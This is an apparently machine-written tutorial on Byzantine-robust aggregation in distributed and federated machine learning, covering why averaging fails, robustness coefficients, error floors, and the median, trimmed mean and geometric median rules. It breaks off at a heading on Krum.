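# Robust aggregation and outlier filtering in distributed machine learning

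## Distributed training and why averaging fails

When many machines train one model together, each proposes a change to the model, and a central machine combines the proposals and applies the result. Some proposals may be wrong because a machine has a fault, its data are corrupt, or its owner wants the training to fail. The usual rule is to average the proposals, which gives no protection against even one bad machine. A robust aggregation rule combines them so that a minority of wrong proposals does little harm, often by discarding those far from the rest.

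### One round of training

A machine-learning model can be treated as a long list of numbers, its parameter vector θ, which determines the model's answer to any input. A loss function measures how wrong that answer is on a given data point, and training means finding a θ with a low average loss. The gradient of the loss is a vector that contains the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and takes a small step in the opposite direction.

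Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and predicts θ times its input. The data point has input 2 and correct answer 4, the loss is half the squared error, and θ is currently 3. The model predicts 6, so the error is 2 and the loss is 2. The gradient is the error times the input, which is 4. A step of size 0.1 moves θ to 3 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.6, and the loss drops to 0.72.

Computing the gradient over a large dataset at every step is too slow, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and the standard deviation of the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the mini-batch size.

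There are two ways to spread the work over many machines, which Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*, call data parallelism and model parallelism. In model parallelism each machine handles a piece of the model. In data parallelism, the setting for robust aggregation, each machine has a full copy of the model and a share of the data. These machines are the workers, n of them, and a worker may be a processor, a phone or a whole hospital. A further machine, the server, runs the training in rounds. It sends the current θ to every worker. Each worker computes a gradient on a mini-batch of its own data and returns it as its update v. The server then applies an aggregation rule F to the n updates and takes a step of size γ:

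θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ · F(v₁, …, vₙ)

If F is the average and all workers draw on the same kind of data, the n workers together compute what one machine would compute with an n times larger mini-batch, which is why averaging became the default.

Because the rounds are synchronous, the server can detect when a worker sends nothing, which makes a missing update easier to handle than a wrong one that arrives on time. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) treats a missing update as a vector of zeros. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) removes the worker, since only a faulty worker fails to send an update in a synchronous system.

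### Data centres, organisations and phones

In a data centre one operator owns all the workers and all the data. In federated learning, a term that Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2016, the raw data stay with whoever holds them and only updates travel. A federated worker often takes several gradient steps on its own before it reports, so its update is a change in parameters instead of a single gradient. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, split federated learning further into "cross-silo" training among organisations and "cross-device" training among phones and other gadgets, and give typical figures for each:

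| | Data centre | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers | 1 to 1,000 machines | 2 to 100 organisations | up to 10 billion devices |
| Data | stored centrally; the operator can shuffle them among workers | stay with each organisation | stay on each device |
| Availability | almost always | almost always | a fraction at any time; 5% or more of a round's participants drop out |
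| Taking part | potentially every round | potentially every round | probably once in the whole training run |

The boundaries are loose. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) puts the usual number of organisations at dozens or hundreds. Google trains parts of its Gboard keyboard on users' devices, and Apple has trained its "Hey Siri" voice classifier the same way. Such a run typically uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

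These differences matter for robustness. A data-centre operator can distribute the data at random, so that honest workers' gradients differ only by noise, and can inspect a suspicious machine. A federated server can do neither. A hospital that sends wrong updates can also do so in every round and adapt them as training goes on, while a phone may be able to send only one.

### What "Byzantine" means

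The word "Byzantine" comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow an agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". Lamport later explained that he used a story because stories attract attention to a problem. He originally made the generals Albanian, but changed this after someone reminded him that Albanians also live outside Albania.

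The 1982 paper set two requirements: all loyal generals must adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. Its best-known result, which concerns the first requirement, is that agreement with unsigned messages is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal, because a traitor can tell different generals different things. A trusted server removes this problem because it collects every update and sends everybody the same model. (Without a server, the same limit applies. Liu and colleagues note that workers connected peer to peer can imitate a server-based algorithm if fewer than a third of them are bad.) The second requirement remains, and Lamport and colleagues left it informal because a bad plan was hard to define precisely. Much of the theory of robust aggregation is an attempt to define what counts as bad for model updates.

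A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything, whether by accident or on purpose. An honest worker follows the procedure on uncorrupted data. The designer assumes that there are at most f Byzantine workers, and the server does not know which ones they are. Bouhata and colleagues list milder faults from the older literature on distributed systems: a crash, in which a component loses its internal state; an omission, in which it fails to respond; and a timing fault, in which it responds too early or too late. Arbitrary behaviour includes all of these, as well as bugs that produce wrong arithmetic, stalled processes, mislabelled training data (called data poisoning if deliberate) and groups of machines under one attacker's control.

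In this model, Byzantine workers cannot make other workers faulty, falsify their messages or block them, as *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning* (2023) states. The model also assumes that the server is honest.

Within those limits, researchers usually assume the strongest possible attackers, who know the aggregation rule, see the honest updates before choosing their own, and cooperate. Blanchard and colleagues assumed this in 2017, and recent work such as *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) and *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) still does. The assumption exaggerates what attackers can do in most real systems. Someone who controls a few phones receives the current model but has no obvious way to read what a million other phones are sending. Critics have also called the whole threat model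 unrealistic where trusted parties own the workers. The argument for keeping it is that a guarantee against the strongest attacker also holds against every weaker one, and against accidental faults. The drawback is that a rule may look worse in theory than it is in practice.

### One worker is enough to control an average

Blanchard and colleagues proved that no linear rule survives a single Byzantine worker. A linear rule multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds the results:

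F(v₁, …, vₙ) = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₙvₙ

Let U be any vector the attacker likes, and let worker n be Byzantine. It sends

vₙ = (U − λ₁v₁ − … − λₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

The server multiplies this vector by λₙ and adds the honest terms, which cancel, so F equals U. The proof covers the plain average, where every weight is 1/n, and the weighted averages common in federated learning, where workers with more data count for more. Giving the attacker a small weight does not help, because the attacker can send a proportionally larger vector. A weight of zero would help, but the server would have to know which worker is the attacker.

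Five numbers show the effect. Four honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1. The attacker wants the server to step in the opposite direction, with an output of −1. Five times −1 is −5, the honest updates sum to 4, and so the attacker sends −9:

(0.8 + 0.9 + 1.1 + 1.2 − 9) / 5 = −1

To get an output of −100, the attacker would send −504. It needs to know the honest updates only to hit its target exactly. If it guesses that they sum to 4.4, it sends −9.4 and gets −1.08, which serves its purpose nearly as well. A broken machine can ruin the round without this information by accidentally returning an absurdly large number.

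Avent and colleagues remark that an adversary with only one client "may be insignificant" in cross-device training but could matter enormously in cross-silo training. Under plain averaging, this understates the cross-device risk, because one phone can replace the model with any other in a single round if nothing limits the size of an update. Later honest rounds may repair the damage, but an attack in the last round leaves no time for that.

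Avoiding this failure requires a rule that is not linear. The median of the five numbers above, for example, is 0.9 whether the attacker sends −9 or −504. But non-linearity is not sufficient. Blanchard and colleagues point out that picking the most central update, the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, withstands one Byzantine worker but fails against two. Suppose five honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2. One attacker sends 100 and the other sends 595, which makes the average of all seven updates exactly 100. The average is always the point with the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks the first attacker's update. This is why the analysis has to allow for cooperation between attackers, and why Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, measures each update only against its nearest neighbours.

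### Why half is the limit

Better rules can handle more Byzantine workers, but no rule can tolerate half the workers being Byzantine if the server has only the updates. Suppose that five of ten workers send −1 and five send +1. If the first five are honest, the right output is −1, and if the other five are honest, it is +1. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same output, which is off by at least 1 in at least one case. The attackers can make this error arbitrarily large by sending values farther from the honest ones.

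Liu and colleagues prove the same for the outcome of a whole training run. Suppose there are two workers, one of them Byzantine, and an algorithm that is guaranteed to finish within a distance ε of the honest worker's best model. The Byzantine worker behaves like an honest one whose best model lies more than 2ε away. To meet this guarantee whichever worker is Byzantine, the algorithm would have to finish within ε of two points that are more than 2ε apart, which is impossible. Their proof is for deterministic algorithms, but choosing between the two workers by coin toss also fails at least half the time in at least one of the two cases.

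*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) states the condition for aggregation rules as n − 2f > 0, which means that a majority of workers must be honest. Otherwise, no rule can keep its output within any fixed multiple of the honest updates' own spread. An honest majority is not always enough. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) showed that the tolerable share of Byzantine workers falls below one half when honest workers' data differ in certain ways. A server can sometimes go past the limit if it has something besides the updates to check against, such as trusted data of its own.

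### The honest loss

Ordinary distributed training minimises the average loss over all n workers' data. With Byzantine workers this aim stops making sense. A Byzantine worker can report gradients of a loss it has invented, or vectors that are not the gradient of anything. The replacement is the honest loss, the average over honest workers only. If Lᵢ(θ) is the average loss on worker i's data and exactly n − f workers are honest, then

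honest loss at θ = (1 / (n − f)) × the sum of Lᵢ(θ) over the honest workers

Allouah and colleagues call an algorithm resilient, with error ε, if it outputs a model whose honest loss is at most ε above the lowest possible. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) has a similar definition and requires the guarantee to hold in every execution, whichever workers are bad. Nobody can guarantee finding the lowest loss for a neural network, so researchers settle for a model at which the gradient of the honest loss is small.

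Under this definition, an honest worker with unusual data counts toward the honest loss as much as any other, so a filter that always discards its updates fails at the task even when there is no attacker. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) make this point in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* for applications such as content moderation, where genuine users disagree about which words are abusive. Removing outliers there can amount to ignoring a minority's views.

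Faulty updates are hard to identify because honest updates also differ from one another. Lamport and colleagues observed that majority voting makes a computer reliable only if all working processors produce the same output, in which case any deviation proves a fault. In training, two honest workers almost never send the same vector. They draw different mini-batches, and in federated learning they also hold different data, which is called heterogeneity. An attacker can therefore give its update about the same size and variance as the honest ones, leaving the server no clear way to tell them apart.

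Filtering also reduces accuracy. In the five-number example, the median was 0.9 and the honest average was 1, so the result was off by 0.1 even though the defence succeeded. The choice of rule accounts for only some of this loss. For strongly convex problems (roughly, those with a bowl-shaped loss), *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) establishes a minimum error that no algorithm can beat while Byzantine workers are present.

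The last difficulty is privacy. A filter compares individual updates, which can reveal a good deal about the data behind them. To protect their data, workers may add random noise to their updates, which makes honest workers look less alike. Or they may use secure aggregation, a form of cryptography that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. A sum is a linear rule, so the lemma applies again, and one Byzantine worker can make the server output any value.

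## How an outlier is defined, and the error that cannot be removed

Whether an update counts as an outlier depends on its distance from the others relative to the spread of the honest updates, so no fixed cutoff distance will work. An update of 3 is almost certainly wrong if the honest updates lie between 0.8 and 1.2, but unremarkable if they range from −5 to 5. The server cannot compute this spread because it does not know which updates are honest.

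The spread of all n updates is a poor basis for detecting outliers because outliers can increase it enough to avoid detection, an effect statisticians call masking. Suppose eight honest workers send values close to 1, two Byzantine workers both send 100, and the server discards anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. The two bad values raise the mean to 20.8 and the standard deviation to 39.6, so they lie only 2 standard deviations from the mean and the server keeps them. If they were a million instead, they would still lie 2 standard deviations from the mean, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to their distance from it.

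For this reason, the theory mostly defines what a good output is rather than classifying updates one at a time. A rule may produce such an output by discarding updates, shrinking them or taking a median.

### The 2017 definition: pointing the right way

Blanchard and colleagues required the output to point in roughly the right direction. Let g be the true gradient, and suppose that the honest updates are independent draws from a single distribution with mean g. A rule F is (α, f)-resilient, for some angle α below 90 degrees, if whatever the f Byzantine workers send,

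E[F] · g ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖² > 0

Here E[F] is the output averaged over the randomness of the mini-batches, ‖g‖ is the length of g, and the dot is the inner product (multiply the matching entries of two vectors and add the results). A positive inner product means the vectors are less than 90 degrees apart, so a small enough step against E[F] reduces the loss. If E[F] is within distance r of g, and r is less than ‖g‖, the inequality holds with sin α = r/‖g‖.

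A further condition limits the output's size by requiring the averages of ‖F‖², ‖F‖³ and ‖F‖⁴ to stay below some combination of the same averages for honest updates. Without this limit, the output could point in the right direction on average and still vary widely from round to round.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that their own rule, Krum, is (α, f)-resilient if n > 2f + 2 and the gradient noise is small compared with the gradient:

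η(n, f) · σ < ‖g‖

where σ² is the variance of one honest update, summed over all the model's parameters, and

η(n, f)² = 2 · [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)]

With ten workers and f = 2, η is exactly 6, so the noise must be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. If a worker's noise is currently as large as the gradient, its mini-batch must grow by a factor of more than 36. The condition gets harder to meet as the number of workers grows, even when f stays the same fraction of them. With 100 workers and f = 20, η is about 36 and the mini-batch must grow by a factor of about 1,300. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller η was possible.

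More seriously, the condition must eventually fail, because the gradient approaches zero near a good model while the noise generally does not. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledged this, and they guarantee only that the model reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most η · σ. Within that region, Byzantine workers can bias the output without standing out from the noise.

The definition needed replacing for two other reasons. It assumes that all honest updates come from one distribution, which excludes most federated learning. Also, α depends on the noise and the current gradient as well as the rule, so α cannot be used to rank rules. Two definitions from 2022 replaced the angle with a distance from the average of the honest updates, and the current standard generalises both.

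### The current definition: error relative to honest spread

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced (f, κ)-robustness. A rule F has this property if, for every possible list of n updates and every set S containing n − f of them,

‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − mean(S)‖² ≤ κ · var(S)

where var(S) is the average squared distance of the updates in S from their mean. The number κ is the robustness coefficient, and a smaller κ is better. S stands for the honest workers. The inequality has to hold for every S because any set of that size might be the honest one.

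The definition involves no probabilities, gradients or assumptions about the data. If a rule's output scales with its inputs, multiplying every update by ten multiplies both sides of the inequality by a hundred, so κ has no units and describes only the rule. If all the updates in S are identical, var(S) is zero and the output must equal that shared update.

The aggregate must stay close to the mean of every S, including sets that contain the attacker's update. These sets are not necessarily the hardest, because a distant value increases the variance of S along with the error. In the earlier example, the four honest updates are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. If an attacker sends −9, the median of all five updates is 0.9. The honest updates have mean 1 and variance 0.025, so the squared error is 0.01 and the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.4. If S is instead −9, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, its mean is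 −1.55, which is 2.45 away from the median, but its variance is 18.5, so the ratio is only 0.32.

A rule that satisfies the inequality with κ = 1 also satisfies it with κ = 2, so the definition does not assign each rule a single number. Bareilles and colleagues fixed this in 2026 by taking the smallest κ that works:

κ*(F) = the supremum of ‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − mean(S)‖² / var(S), over all updates and all S

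They leave out cases in which numerator and denominator are both zero. Any single example gives a lower bound on κ*. The five numbers above show that the median of five values has a κ* of at least 0.4 when f = 1. A convergence guarantee requires an upper bound, which must be proved for every input. Upper bounds can be loose. Bareilles and colleagues improved one for Krum that earlier work had described as tight.

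They also call κ* "an" optimal measure of robustness rather than "the" optimal one, since one might want more from a rule than closeness to the honest average. κ* also covers only the worst case. Allouah and colleagues found in *Fixing by Mixing* that an extra processing step greatly improved the accuracy of one rule whose κ was already of the best possible order. They suspected that an average-case analysis would explain the difference.

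### Why κ cannot be zero

*Fixing by Mixing* gives a short proof that no rule can have κ = 0, which would mean always returning the honest average. Suppose there are ten workers and f = 2, with eight updates equal to 0 and two equal to 1.

The eight zeros may be the honest updates. They are identical, so their variance is zero and the rule must output exactly 0, whatever its κ. But the honest workers may instead be the two that sent 1 and six of those that sent 0. Then the honest mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the honest variance is

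(6 × 0.25² + 2 × 0.75²) / 8 = 0.1875

The output is still 0 because the server received the same ten numbers. The squared error is 0.25² = 0.0625, and 0.0625 / 0.1875 = 1/3, so no (2, κ)-robust rule for ten workers can have κ below 1/3.

For general n and f, put n − f updates at 0 and f at 1. If the ones are honest, the honest mean is f/(n − f) and the honest variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared mean by the variance gives

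κ ≥ f / (n − 2f)

The bound also applies to κ*. It grows without limit as f approaches half of n, where the requirements contradict each other outright.

In the damaging case, the Byzantine workers send 0, exactly like most of the honest ones, so inspecting the updates could not expose them. The error arises because the rule ignores two honest workers with unusual data. Outputting 0.125 as a compromise would not help. If the two ones came from attackers, the attackers could send a million instead of 1, and a rule that moved an eighth of the way towards them would be wrong by 125,000 even though all the honest workers agreed.

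*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) lists minimum κ values of 0.33, 0.75 and 2 for Byzantine shares of 20%, 30% and 40%. The same formula gives the other rows below. The last column is the square root of κ, which turns the bound back into a distance.

| Share of workers assumed Byzantine | Smallest possible κ | Error this permits, in honest standard deviations |
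| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.41 |
| 45% | 4.5 | 2.12 |
| 49% | 24.5 | 4.95 |

These figures are for an ideal rule. Allouah and colleagues wrote in *Robust Distributed Learning* that they knew of no rule that reached f/(n − 2f) exactly, although some come within a constant factor of it.

### From one round to a whole training run

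The coefficient κ limits the error in a single round. To see what it does to a trained model, let g now be the gradient of the honest loss at the current model and R the rule's output. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that there is a limit M on how quickly its gradient changes as the model moves. With a step size of 1/M, the standard smoothness inequality gives

decrease in honest loss this round ≥ (‖g‖² − ‖R − g‖²) / 2M

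The loss therefore falls whenever the error in the output has a smaller norm than the gradient. If workers compute exact gradients on all their data, the mean of the honest updates is g. Their variance is the heterogeneity, which is at most G² by assumption, so ‖R − g‖² is at most κG². Training makes progress as long as ‖g‖² exceeds κG².

Let Δ be the amount by which the honest loss initially exceeds its minimum. The total decrease over T rounds cannot be more than Δ. Adding up the inequalities for all T rounds and rearranging gives

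average of ‖g‖² over T rounds ≤ κG² + 2MΔ/T

In practice the server has to return one model, and it cannot see g to find out which was best. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues have it return the model for which the rule's output was shortest, and prove a bound with somewhat larger constants:

‖g‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4MΔ/T

Longer training removes the last term but not the κG² term, which is the error floor. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, describe the error of every such method as the sum of a "Byzantine error" that persists and an "optimization error" that vanishes.

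The ten workers from the previous example show that the error floor is real and not just the result of a loose proof. Let six honest workers have the loss ½θ² and two have ½(θ − 1)². The two Byzantine workers behave as if their loss were ½θ². In every round the server receives eight copies of θ and two of θ − 1. Because eight updates agree, every (2, κ)-robust rule outputs θ, and training ends at 0. More rounds or better hardware would not change this. The honest workers' average loss is lowest at θ = 0.25. At 0 its gradient is −0.25, whose square is 0.0625, a third of G² = 0.1875.

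An algorithm that does not use such a rule can do a little better by stopping at 0.125, halfway between the two possible answers. The honest gradient then has length 0.125 whichever workers are honest, and its square is a quarter of the previous value. This is safe only if the designer knows a limit on how far honest workers can differ. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah et al.) proves that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below ¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G² when G² is the only limit on heterogeneity. Changing the method can therefore improve the best guarantee by a constant factor, but it cannot eliminate the error.

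Byzantine workers also slow the decline of the part of the error that training can remove. Shi and colleagues derived the minimum number of stochastic gradients needed to reduce the optimisation error to a given level. One term in their bound shrinks as the number of workers grows, as it would in ordinary distributed training, but another term, proportional to κσ², does not. If the Byzantine share stays the same, adding more workers therefore eventually stops making training faster.

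### When disagreement grows with the gradient

Assuming a single limit G² on heterogeneity for every possible model is a strong assumption that can fail even in least-squares regression. Allouah and colleagues give an example with two honest workers, each holding one data point. The first worker's loss is ½θ². The second's data point has input 0, so its loss does not depend on θ. Their gradients are θ and 0, with variance θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once θ is large enough.

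The more general assumption, (G, B)-dissimilarity, allows honest workers to disagree more when the honest loss is steep:

variance of the honest workers' gradients ≤ G² + B² ‖g‖²

In the two-worker example, the mean gradient is θ/2 and its square equals the variance, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) explain in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that G reflects how far apart the workers' best models are, and B reflects how much their gradients differ in scale. In the example, the first worker's best model is also a best model for the second, because all models are equally good for the second worker.

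The descent argument works as before, except that ‖R − g‖² can now be as large as κ(G² + B²‖g‖²). Subtracting this from ‖g‖² leaves (1 − κB²)‖g‖² − κG², and the result is

average of ‖g‖² over T rounds ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2MΔ/((1 − κB²)T)

The factor 1 − κB² appears in both terms, so a larger B raises the floor and slows training. With κ = 1/3, the floor is 0.33G² when B² = 0, 0.5G² when B² = 1, G² when B² = 2, and 3.3G² when B² = 2.7. At B² = 2.7 the vanishing term is also ten times larger than when B² = 0. At B² = 3 the product κB² equals 1 and there is no guarantee. The error in the output can then be as large as the gradient, so Byzantine workers may be able to cancel the step. Allouah and colleagues also saw some slowdown in their experiments, but left open whether every robust method must have it.

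If G = 0 and κB² < 1, the floor vanishes even though honest workers have different data. Ruan and colleagues mention over-parameterised models in this context, which have enough parameters for a single setting of them to be best for every honest worker at once. Byzantine workers can slow the training of such a model but cannot keep the honest gradient away from zero, at least if the honest workers compute exact gradients.

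For the best conceivable rule, with κ = f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 becomes

f/n < 1 / (2 + B²)

Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can give a guarantee beyond this share, which is one half when B = 0, a third when B² = 1 and a quarter when B² = 2. For convex losses, they also derived a value of B² that always suffices, which is twice the ratio of the largest curvature of any worker's loss to the smallest curvature of the honest loss, minus one. If that ratio is 10, B² is 19 and the share is below 5%. The smallest valid B² may be much lower, so using this value can underestimate what a real system can tolerate.

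Allouah and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ten honest workers that each held images of only one digit. Between one and nine Byzantine workers sent gradients with the sign reversed. All four rules failed to converge once the Byzantine share exceeded a quarter. The older limit of one half cannot explain this, but the new limit of 1/(2 + B²) can if B² is about 2. They could estimate B only roughly, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the limit is below one half than that the formula gives its exact value.

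### The floor from gradient noise

So far the workers have computed exact gradients. With mini-batches, honest updates differ even if everyone has the same data, and the rule's permitted error grows with the noise as well. Ruan and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient then falls, at a rate of 1/√T, towards a floor of order

κσ²/(1 − κB²) + κG²/(1 − κB²)

Noise leaves a permanent error because attackers can make the error point the same way every round. In ordinary training, the noise points in a different direction each round, so small steps can average it out. If the gradient has length 1, the noise has standard deviation 3 and κ is 1/3, the permitted error is about √(1/3) × 3 = 1.7. This is longer than the gradient, so the output could point in the opposite direction in every round, even with identical data. Smaller steps slow this drift but do not change where it ends up.

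The error floor has two parts that need different remedies: σ², from noise in the gradients, and G², from differences between workers' data. Making the mini-batch four times larger cuts σ² to a quarter but doesn't change G². Workers can also eliminate the noise part by sending momentum, a running average of their past gradients, but averaging over time doesn't reduce differences in the data, such as those between two hospitals' patients.

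Ruan and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds by constructing a training problem and an (f, κ)-robust rule that makes close to the largest permitted error in every round. Training with this rule ends at a floor of the stated order, so nobody can prove a floor of lower order from κ, G, B and σ alone. A specific rule may still do better than its κ implies, because it need not make its worst error in every round.

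*Robust Distributed Learning*, by contrast, gives a bound that applies to every algorithm and is of order fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f). The results agree for an ideal rule, since substituting κ = f/(n − 2f) into κG²/(1 − κB²) gives the same expression. For rules with a larger κ, Ruan and colleagues' floor is higher. On noise, they cite an earlier proof that any method that ignores which worker sent which update has an error of at least order (f/n)σ².

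Their experiments separated the two parts on MNIST with 17 workers, none of them Byzantine. With similar data and only one image per mini-batch, robust rules applied to plain gradients did much worse than averaging. With 64 images per mini-batch and very different data, a noticeable gap remained, and momentum barely changed it.

### More tolerance means a higher floor

A designer chooses f before training, usually without knowing how many workers are Byzantine. Setting f high as a precaution increases f/(n − 2f), and with it the lowest floor that any rule can guarantee. With ten workers, raising f from 2 to 4 increases the minimum κ from 0.33 to 2. If B² is 1, the floor is 0.5G² at f = 2, and there is no guarantee at f = 4.

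Part of this error remains even when nobody attacks. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves that a rule's worst-case error with no Byzantine workers rises with the number it can tolerate. In the example with zeros and ones, a rule built for f = 2 must output 0 when eight of ten updates are 0, because the other two may come from attackers. If all ten workers are honest, the correct average is 0.2, the variance is 0.16, and the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. In general, this ratio is f/(n − f).

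Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, covered the cases in between. If a designer builds a rule for f Byzantine workers and only a of them exist, then

κ ≥ f / (n − a − f)

For ten workers, the smallest possible values are:

| Rule built for | No Byzantine workers | Two | Four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f = 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | no guarantee |
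| f = 3 | 0.43 | 0.6 | no guarantee |
| f = 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |

With two real attackers, preparing for four instead of two triples the minimum κ. Chen and colleagues also found a rule that stays within a factor of 84 of the bound whenever f is at least a. This establishes how the minimum κ grows with f, but that factor is far too large to predict the accuracy of a real system.

Choosing a low f just to preserve accuracy is risky, as the cells without a guarantee show. Overestimating the number of attackers reduces accuracy by a limited amount as long as κB² stays below 1, but underestimating it by one can make the aggregation fail completely. Chen and colleagues give the example of the trimmed mean, which drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. If f is 2 and three attackers send enormous values, one of those values stays in the average and can move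 it as far as the attacker likes.

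## Choosing an aggregation rule

The established aggregation rules use different information about the updates. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. The geometric median, Krum and MultiKrum use distances between whole updates, and Bulyan does both. Norm clipping depends only on an update's length, and sign voting only on its signs.

Suppose that seven workers train a model with two parameters. Five are honest and send

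(1.0, 0.9), (1.1, 1.0), (0.9, 1.1), (1.0, 1.0), (1.2, 0.8)

The other two are Byzantine and both send (−10, −10). The honest updates have a mean of (1.04, 0.96) and a standard deviation of 0.14. The plain average of all seven updates is about (−2.11, −2.17), which points almost exactly opposite to the honest mean. Computing this average takes the server O(nd) operations, meaning a constant times nd, where d is the number of parameters. No rule can be much faster, because the server has to read all nd numbers.

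### The median and the trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median sorts the n values of each parameter and outputs the middle one:

F(v₁, …, vₙ)ₖ = median of the kth entries of v₁, …, vₙ

The sorted values for the first parameter are −10, −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is 1.0. The median for the second parameter is 0.9. The output (1.0, 0.9) is 0.07 from the honest mean, or half an honest standard deviation. As long as f is below n/2, the median of each parameter stays within the range of the honest values, however large the attackers' numbers are.

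The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the other n − 2f. With f = 2, trimming the first parameter removes both −10s along with 1.1 and 1.2, which leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. The output is about (0.97, 0.90). Both entries are slightly too small because both attackers sent low values, so trimming the largest values removes only honest ones.

Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019), in *Cronus*, give the median's running time as O(nd log n), which is the cost of sorting, and the trimmed mean can use the same sort. Allouah and colleagues proved upper bounds on κ, the worst squared error relative to the honest variance, for any f below n/2:

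median: κ ≤ 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))²

trimmed mean: κ ≤ 6 · f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))

Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, because the squared error and the variance are both sums over the parameters. If the squared error is at most κ times the variance for each parameter, the total squared error is at most κ times the total variance. A year earlier, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gave bounds for these two rules, but they grew with the number of workers or parameters.

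As f becomes a smaller share of n, the trimmed mean's bound falls towards zero, as the ideal f/(n − 2f) does, while the median's bound never drops below 4. A better proof could lower that 4, but not to zero. Suppose that five honest workers send −1, five send +1, and a single Byzantine worker sends +1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1. The Byzantine value breaks the tie and makes the median +1, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 1. The trimmed mean with f = 1 drops one value at each end and averages the other nine, so the extra +1 moves the result only to 1/9, for a ratio of about 0.01.

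The median can also fail without any attacker. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0) and training stops, although every worker sent a nonzero update. This can happen to a language model's parameters for a rare word, which appears in only a few workers' text. The trimmed mean also leaves a parameter unchanged if f or fewer workers send a nonzero value for it.

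### The geometric median

The geometric median generalises the one-dimensional median to whole vectors. It is the point y with the smallest total distance to the updates:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = the y that minimises ‖y − v₁‖ + … + ‖y − vₙ‖

Because the distances are not squared, each worker's update pulls on y with a strength of exactly 1, however far away it is. Squaring them would make the solution the plain average, and the pull would grow with distance, so an attacker whose update is far from y would pull harder.

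In the example, the geometric median is exactly y = (1.0, 0.9), which is the first honest worker's update and also the coordinate-wise median. At that point, the two attackers pull y down and left with a combined strength of 2, while the other four honest workers pull it up and right with a combined strength of 2.44. The vector sum of these pulls has a strength of 0.79, and it would have to exceed 1 to move y off the first worker's update. Moving the attackers out to (−1,000,000, −1,000,000) would not change the geometric median.

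The geometric median has no closed formula in general. Weiszfeld's algorithm starts from a guess, weights each update by the inverse of its distance from the guess, takes the weighted average as the next guess, and repeats. Each pass takes O(nd) time, and the server stops when the guess barely changes. Adding a small constant to the distances prevents division by zero.

The bound that Allouah and colleagues proved for the geometric median is the same as for the coordinate-wise median, and both rules tolerate any f below n/2. Their typical failures are also similar. In the example with five workers at −1 and six at +1, the geometric median is also +1, because the two rules coincide in one dimension. Neither rule requires f as an input, unlike the trimmed mean, Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan.

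### Krum

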